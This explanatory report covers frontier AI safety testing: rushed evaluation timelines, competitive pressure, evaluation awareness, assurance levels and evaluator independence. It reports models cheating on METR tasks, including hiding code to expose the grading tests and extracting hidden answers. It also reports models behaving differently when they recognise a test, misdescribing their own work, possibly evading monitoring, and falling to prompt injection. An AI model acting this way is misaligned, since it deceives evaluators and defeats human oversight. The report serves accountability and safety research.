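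A company could reasonably object to parts of the grading. The reviewers used their own judgement in weighting the indicators, and one indicator, whether the company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, doesn't measure how well it tests its models. But most of the indicators concern things a company does or publishes, and an F for DeepSeek or Mistral probably doesn't depend on that one indicator.

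Critics can also embarrass a developer by accusing it of breaking its own safety policy, but the developer can avoid this by changing the policy. Critics can then object to the change, but they can no longer accuse the company of a breach. The index's reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping their promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

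The complaints about late and missing model cards may have worked better. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the same day as the model, as critics had wanted. But the timing is weak evidence that the complaints were the cause, because OpenAI could have had several other reasons to publish promptly.

Publicity has failed more clearly in the case of transparency. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers had added new indicators and companies, so the drop may overstate the decline in disclosure. Still, three rounds of published scores had produced little lasting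 improvement in the average. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more if it wants to, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Public scores may work better when they measure a risk to the buyer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Within 15 attacks, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight Nvidia model. A business that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to prefer Gemini.

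Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, also leads OpenAI's safety panel, and an OpenAI model did best in the tracker's test of cheating on tasks. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model still came last on prompt injection. Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", but it is too new to have changed what anyone releases.

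Legal pressure may soon matter more than any of these scores. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models, and that the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

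## How much does thorough testing slow development?

Outside testing takes time, and a developer with close rivals has little of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one index of what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

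### What four weeks of testing costs

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that would be the best in the world for seven weeks if released immediately. If the developer spends four weeks testing it before release, it loses 57% of that time. If it tests earlier versions during training and spends one week testing the final model, it loses 14%. But one week is enough only if the earlier results still hold for the final model.

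Sometimes they won't, because further training can change how a model behaves. If the developer has to do the other three weeks of testing half the time, the average delay is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 weeks, or 36% of the lead. That is still much less than a four-week delay every time, as long as the developer does the extra testing when it needs to.

Seven weeks probably understates how much time a company has. Epoch AI counts models, so a company can overtake itself, as OpenAI did when o1-mini and then o1 led for a total of 194 days. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if few customers would switch over the difference. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, just short of GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.29, although the uncertainty range around each score was more than 10 points wide.

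How much a delay hurts a developer also depends on what rivals do. If every developer tests for four weeks, each model comes out four weeks later but so does its successor, so each model still gets its seven weeks at the top. A shared rule therefore sets a developer back much less than a promise it makes alone. Companies that the rule doesn't cover could still catch up, but they may be some way behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI.

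Testing can delay each release without slowing development, because engineers can train the next model while testers examine the last one. If a developer finishes a model every 12 weeks and testing takes four weeks, each model comes out four weeks later than it otherwise would, but the developer still releases one every 12 weeks.

The delays add up if the developer needs each model to help build the next and can't use it internally until testing ends. Each cycle then takes 16 weeks instead of 12. The developer produces a quarter fewer models in a year, and the tenth model arrives 40 weeks late.

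This second case is becoming more realistic. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. The more a company relies on its newest model for research, the more it slows down when it keeps that model from its staff. METR has argued that models can be dangerous as soon as staff start using them, so tests early enough to prevent this harm may also slow development the most.

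### How long evaluators get

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. That is four weeks, as in the example, but outside evaluators often get much less time.

Some of OpenAI's testers had only days for safety tests in April 2025, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). One of them called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. METR's tests of o3 and o4-mini, two models OpenAI released that month, ran longer, for 15 days.

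The table shows some of the testing periods that developers and evaluators have since published, which miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
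| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

All of these are shorter than 20 business days. But the list leaves out every test with no published length, and it stops in April 2026, before the summer's incidents and Anthropic's promise of earlier access for government testers. It also relies on research by Claude Opus 4.6, which miclchen only spot-checked.

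Apollo Research had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, but expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. That was better than a hurried assessment, which could have falsely reassured the public, but Anthropic released the model on 5 February without Apollo's assessment.

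The number of days only partly measures thoroughness. An evaluator with a ready-made test may learn more in three days than another who spends three weeks building one. Some tests can't be hurried, though. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, lets a model work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). When GPT-6 Astra attacked AISI's hardest simulated network, the median run took almost two days. Running ten copies of a test at once doesn't make any single run shorter.

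So evaluators will probably need more time as models take on longer tasks. The skills that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports METR's own tests. But developers have an incentive to shorten testing, since in a faster race they lose more ground with each week they wait.

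### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take competition into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

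OpenAI attached four conditions to this adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The reasoning is easiest to defend for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, blocking the same request prevents less harm. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. If a rival's agents might escape and attack other companies, OpenAI agents that might do the same would be an additional danger to the public.

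The clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025). The revision looked worse because, as The Decoder noted, it came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its testing time. In an announcement about how it meets new legal requirements, OpenAI has since described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The promise to announce any adjustment is valuable because outsiders would at least know when to object.

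Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception goes further than OpenAI's clause in one respect, because it can apply even when all of Anthropic's rivals are careful, as long as they are close. OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival has released something dangerous without comparable safeguards.

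If a seven-week lead isn't significant, this exception could apply most of the time, though a lead in unreleased models might be longer than the public index shows. But a promise to pause would be most useful when competition is close, since developers in Armstrong and colleagues' race model have the most reason to cut safety when their rivals are near.

Anthropic has a serious argument that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. If the most careful company stops and the least careful continues, the world could end up with a worse leader and the same risk. But any company can believe it is the careful one, and each developer that makes its promise conditional gives its rivals another reason not to make an unconditional one.

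Neither policy perfectly predicts what developers will do. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 without waiting for rivals to do the same.

### What drug deadlines suggest

Drug regulation provides some evidence about how deadlines affect the quality of safety decisions. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began collecting fees from drug companies and agreed to decide faster in return. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

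Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the New England Journal of Medicine, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. They initially reported serious problems in 14% of these drugs and 3% of the others.

The FDA said it couldn't reproduce those numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official there, objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval near the deadline is normal and doesn't show that anyone was rushing.

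Carpenter then corrected the figures to 15% and 5%. He admitted missing four or five of the "black box" warnings that mark the most serious risks, but said the FDA's records had missed some too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected study compared 88 drugs approved near a deadline with 226 others, so the percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, few enough that a few missed warnings make a noticeable difference.

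A larger follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), which also counted safety alerts, found that decisions cluster before deadlines and that drugs approved just before one have more safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say that the study contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for these, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Carpenter was defending his own work and Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had responded to the 2008 study.

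Deadlines probably affect when people decide. It is less clear whether they make the decisions worse, because a drug with doubtful evidence might take longer to review and cause more trouble later even without a deadline.

The comparison with AI is loose. A drug company has normally finished its main trials before the FDA's review period begins, so the deadline limits the time for reviewing the evidence. An AI launch date limits the time for the testing itself, which could be worse. The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug, whereas an AI evaluator who runs out of time can usually only report that they did.

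Other differences make a rushed AI release less worrying. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, and can add a filter without starting again. It can't do either once it has published the weights, because people will already have copies.

### Ways to save time without cutting tests

The simplest improvement is to start testing earlier. METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before the release and shared preliminary results six days before it. That left enough time to add a filter or postpone the launch, but probably not to retrain the model.

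One drawback of early access is that evaluators spend part of their time on versions nobody will release. Sharing each version also gives more people a chance to leak or steal the developer's secrets. Evaluators then have to use the last week of testing to check whether their early results still apply. It would be sensible to repeat the tests whose results are most likely to have changed, especially if the developer has retrained the model to fix a fault.

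A developer can also release a model in stages. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the model's public release. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI was responsible for much of this, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws Mythos itself found.

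Staged release lets some people benefit while testing continues. But the developer chooses who gets early access, so a large software company may have months to secure its products while a small hospital has no time at all. Those with early access can also misuse the model or share it with others. And attackers can exploit a disclosed flaw until users install the repair.

The head start is also limited. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If a developer restricts a model to trusted partners for two months, half the time before anyone can download a similar one may already be gone. This is a reason to use those two months to repair the software that most people depend on, and perhaps to include many partners.

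Continuous assessment separates the evaluator's work from the launch date. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of their progress and interviews with researchers, for an assessment that wasn't a pre-release test of one model. Work like this can answer questions that extra days with a finished model can't. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned that a later model might seem to behave better only because it had learned to evade monitoring. METR said ruling this out would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in a traditional pre-release test.

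Thorough testing also requires staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, responded to METR's new access at Anthropic by saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If the six read everything Anthropic's staff produced, they would have little time left for their own tests. They could still do useful work on a few important questions, but nobody should assume they have looked at the rest.

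An evaluator with more access may also be able to tell the public less. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may well be true, but because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR on the points that matter most.

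OpenAI moved in the same direction on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Shared tests could save evaluators preparation time. AISI, for example, can reuse its hardest simulated network instead of spending months building another. If developers also agreed on how to connect models to the tests and report the results, an evaluator with one week could spend most of it testing.

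When evaluators all use the same tests, they miss the same problems. Developers may also start preparing for those tests instead of the dangers the tests are meant to detect. Shared tests wouldn't have helped Apollo much with Claude Opus 4.6, because Apollo needed to develop new experiments. Evaluators should probably use shared tests for routine questions and save their limited time for whatever is new about a model.

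### What the public loses by waiting

Delaying a release also costs users, who lose the value they would have gotten from the new model in the meantime. In the earlier example, an extra week of testing cost the developer $40 million and prevented an average of $100 million in harm. If 20 million people would each get $2 more value that week from the new model than from the one they already use, the delay costs them another $40 million. The total is then $80 million, so the extra week is still worthwhile. At $4 each, the total rises to $120 million and the developer should release the model.

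How much users lose from a delay depends on how much better the new model is than the best one they can already use. A person who waits a week for a slightly better writing assistant loses little. Such small losses are becoming the norm because leading models now overtake each other more often but by smaller steps than in GPT-4's day, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out.

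Delay matters a great deal to some users. A model that finds serious flaws in hospital software can help prevent harm, and each week of delay leaves those flaws open to attack. But criminals could use the same model to attack sooner. A staged release makes the most sense here because defenders can use the model while testing for wider release continues.

Drug deadlines involve a similar trade-off. Even if Carpenter's corrected figures are right and the deadlines caused the whole difference, they led to serious problems in about nine more drugs out of 88. But average review times fell by 14 months, and some patients would have died or suffered during the longer wait. The study didn't measure the benefits of faster reviews, so it doesn't show whether the deadlines did more harm than good.

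A fixed testing period for every AI model would waste time on small updates and might still be too short for a model that can work alone for weeks. It might be better for the developer and its evaluators to agree in advance which tests have to finish before release, with more tests for models that have new abilities or fewer safeguards. A developer that wanted to launch sooner would then have to start the tests sooner or pay for more evaluators.

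## How far can a clean test result be trusted?

A clean test result means that testers looked for a danger and didn't find it. How reassuring that is depends on how likely they were to find the danger if it existed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. If a test would reveal that ability nine times in ten, a clean result cuts the chance to about 2%. If the test would reveal it only three times in ten, the chance falls to about 15%, which isn't much better than before. (These figures are illustrative.)

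Rare misbehaviour is hard to rule out even with a good test. If a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 1%, because the usual 95% upper limit after no failures is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. At a 1% rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would misbehave 10,000 times daily.

Developers used to argue that a model too weak to do anything dangerous must be safe to release. By January 2025 that argument was weakening. Researchers published Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that the argument would fail within a year. It has now failed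 for hacking, at least, since the best models can get through AISI's hardest simulated network.

Developers increasingly have to show that a capable model won't do harm, or that their safeguards would prevent the harm. Tests can miss a danger if the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out, the test was unlike real use, the model detected the test, or the developer changed the system afterwards.

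### Drawing out what a model can do

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got four days, NPR reported. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

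METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that drawing out a model's abilities can defeat even experienced testers. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. (It isn't how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) pointed out.) METR got three very different estimates from the same data:

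| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

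When a model copies a hidden answer, the run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task itself. Counting the run as a success therefore exaggerates the model's ability, while counting it as a failure may understate it. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper limit of that estimate, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

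Anyone hoping for a clean result would prefer the lowest figure, 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion was reasonable, but METR's own measurement did little to support it.

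### Tests unlike real use

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test setting. Most tests use invented companies, scripted users or simplified tools, and a model may act differently in real use.

Developers sometimes use this weakness to discount a bad result. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and used simulated targets instead of people. Those objections are fair, but a low score against simulated people wouldn't have shown that the model was safe around real ones either.

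A safety test can also make models look more reckless than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study published by OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

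OpenAI reported in *How we measure alignment* that models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. A test like this could show a buyer which of two models is safer, but not how safe either one is. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are too few to assume that the next difference between test and real-use results will also make a model look worse than it is.

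### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which can change how it behaves. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested. In real use, they wrongly suspected a test in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. This may be because a planted warning looks a lot like a planted instruction. When the researchers then told models only that they were being evaluated, it made no significant difference, but telling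 them the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

Anthropic's system cards show the problem growing. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 described "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness, though its effects on behaviour appeared modest. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's awareness was significant and that the model didn't always put it into words, so testers who read only its reasoning would miss some of it. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

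Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, released in November, for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. A second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that this awareness was connected to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

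cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The complaint is reasonable, because Anthropic had attempted such an estimate before. It suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and the model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, according to a passage of the system card that the commentator thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic does concede that suspicion of being tested makes the 5.2 models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and outside tests, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported.

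A small outside experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on this and calls it very tentative. The result may differ from that of the OpenAI study, in which announcing a test made no difference, because peralice's sentence also hinted at what the test was for.

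Fable 5.2 also looked almost perfectly honest in most of peralice's other tests. When the automated grader reported cheating, peralice at first suspected that the grader was faulty. But the model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving slightly different numbers from those in its code.

Gray Swan, the safety company behind the tracker launched in December, found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. OpenAI may well have fixed much of what spoiled METR's measurement in June. But a model that recognised the scenarios and behaved well only in them would get the same score.

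METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and hiding its mistakes, OpenAI would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. This is only moderately reassuring, because OpenAI could report only the incidents it caught. Mallen is more positive about today's models and thinks there is fairly strong evidence that they don't game their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal.

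Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. More realistic tests can help for a while, but OpenAI warns that an environment that fools one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

### Changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version that the evaluator tested. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. If anything, this made METR's assessment of the model's research ability too cautious. If a model instead improved after the test, the assessment would not be cautious enough.

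A product's safety can change after testing even if the model doesn't. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to what surrounds the model, such as its standing instructions, filters, memory and access to tools. A developer that gives a chatbot access to a user's email, for example, creates opportunities for harm that didn't exist when evaluators tested the chatbot alone. Such changes can also make a product safer, as did the filter Anthropic added after the government suspended Fable 5.

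Developers make changes like these all the time, so an evaluation can go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

### A safe model and a safe company

Even an accurate test of a model leaves out much of what makes its developer dangerous or safe. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model. An evaluator who tested only OpenAI's public products that month could have correctly given them all a clean result and still missed that model.

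Tests of a company's public product can also miss poor information security. A company can protect that product well and still leave the model's weights poorly guarded. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters that outside evaluators had tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

An evaluator who tests only the model can't learn about the company's decisions, such as whether managers ignored a warning or whether safety staff had enough time to look into it. Brundage and colleagues argue that this information also shows how far to trust the company's other evidence.

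Testing a model can't by itself settle whether Anthropic has met its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of Anthropic's progress, which depends on how its staff use the models as well as on what the models can do. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic said it didn't believe its internal use of the model had doubled the pace. thezvi disputes this, pointing to an estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

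### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system through an API, usually for a few weeks, and reads selected documents | The checks revealed no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
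| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | The company did what it claimed in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
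| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, with independent teams, surprise inspections and records that reveal tampering | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of current practice. Even good evaluations typically lasted a few weeks, focused on one system and took most of the company's statements on trust. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description fairly well. OpenAI gave METR API access, including to a version with protections removed, and updated its answers to a questionnaire.

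The authors thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors found ways to protect trade secrets and agreed on standard methods. An AAL-2 auditor would draw its conclusions mainly from evidence it gathered directly. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic came closer to that level, but it still relied partly on figures Anthropic supplied.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 need tools that don't yet work at the scale of a frontier developer. To rule out a secret training run, for example, auditors would have to account for how the company used its computing power, using records it couldn't alter unnoticed. They would also need secure ways to examine models without exposing the weights or the test questions. When the paper came out, OpenMined had tried one such method with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

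These levels also depend on institutions that haven't developed yet. AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company, and a body that can inspect the audit. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of building a frontier model, so money for the audits themselves probably isn't the main obstacle.

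### The charge of false reassurance

Some critics think model evaluations can do harm by making products seem safer than anyone has shown them to be. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made an early version of this argument in *Safety first?* (2024), after speaking to dozens of people who worked on evaluations. It concluded that Britain's AI safety institute was failing to provide "appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe".

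It first complained that developers can game tests by training a model on the questions or choosing tests that suit it. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a government institute tests one version of a model and the public gets another. Finally, it argued that safety depends on where and how people use a product. Engineers who test an aircraft engine know roughly how an airline will use it, but people use a general-purpose model for everything from homework to medical questions. A test of the model alone therefore reveals little about the safety of a medical app built on it.

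The institute accepted that evaluations help to explore what models can do, but thought they weren't enough on their own. It wanted regulators to test products in the settings where people use them, and argued that evaluations were "meaningless" without the power to block dangerous releases. That last claim goes too far, because AISI and CAISI couldn't block releases either, yet they found faults in OpenAI's products that the company then fixed. The warning about versions has held up better, since the Mythos 5.2 that METR tested differed from the one Anthropic released.

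Evaluators reply that they never promised safety. Britain's AI Safety Institute stated after its first year that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model as safe. It aimed to give governments evidence for deciding whether to intervene. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight", partly because OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions. It still called the exercise an excellent step forward.

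A report that states its limits is more useful than no report, as long as readers notice the limits. eWeek and Transformer both explained how much METR's figure of 11.3 hours depended on how it treated cheating. But journalists had an unusually striking range of numbers to write about. A routine result with a caveat on page 40 could easily reach the public as "independent testers found no serious risk", and a developer has little reason to correct that impression.

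### What an honest report should disclose

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The failures described above suggest some more specific disclosures:

- the exact version tested, with its tools and safeguards, and how it differs from the released product
- how much time and access the evaluators had, and what they left out as a result
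- the number of runs, the scoring rules and how much the result changes under other reasonable rules
- how often the model seemed to recognise the test, and how that affected its behaviour
- which facts the evaluators checked and which they accepted from the developer
- any conflicts of interest, and who could remove material before publication
- which changes to the system would make the result out of date

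METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does well on several of these. It gives all three estimates, describes the cheating and explains OpenAI's right to review the text. It also mentions that the model often reasoned about the test environment, but doesn't estimate how much this affected the results.

Evaluators should also say how likely their test was to catch the danger if it was there, even though planted faults, like the one Anthropic hid for its auditors, would give only a rough estimate. A ministry or hospital that reads "no evidence of danger" needs to know whether the test would have caught nine in ten such dangers or only three in ten.

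## How independent are evaluators from the companies they check?

Even an excellent outside evaluation can leave the public badly informed if the company being tested controls the terms. An evaluator's independence depends on who picks it, who pays it, what it may see, whom it may talk to, and who decides what it publishes. An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways but not others. METR, for example, takes no money from developers but needs an invitation to enter their offices.

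### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed his own company to the idea. Sam Altman replied on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

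The negotiations that followed were difficult. Both companies sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

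| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee | METR and Transluce take no fee |
| What may it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, with a few exclusions | Selected models, data and records, which differ by assessor |
| Whom may it talk to? | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR | Apollo may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
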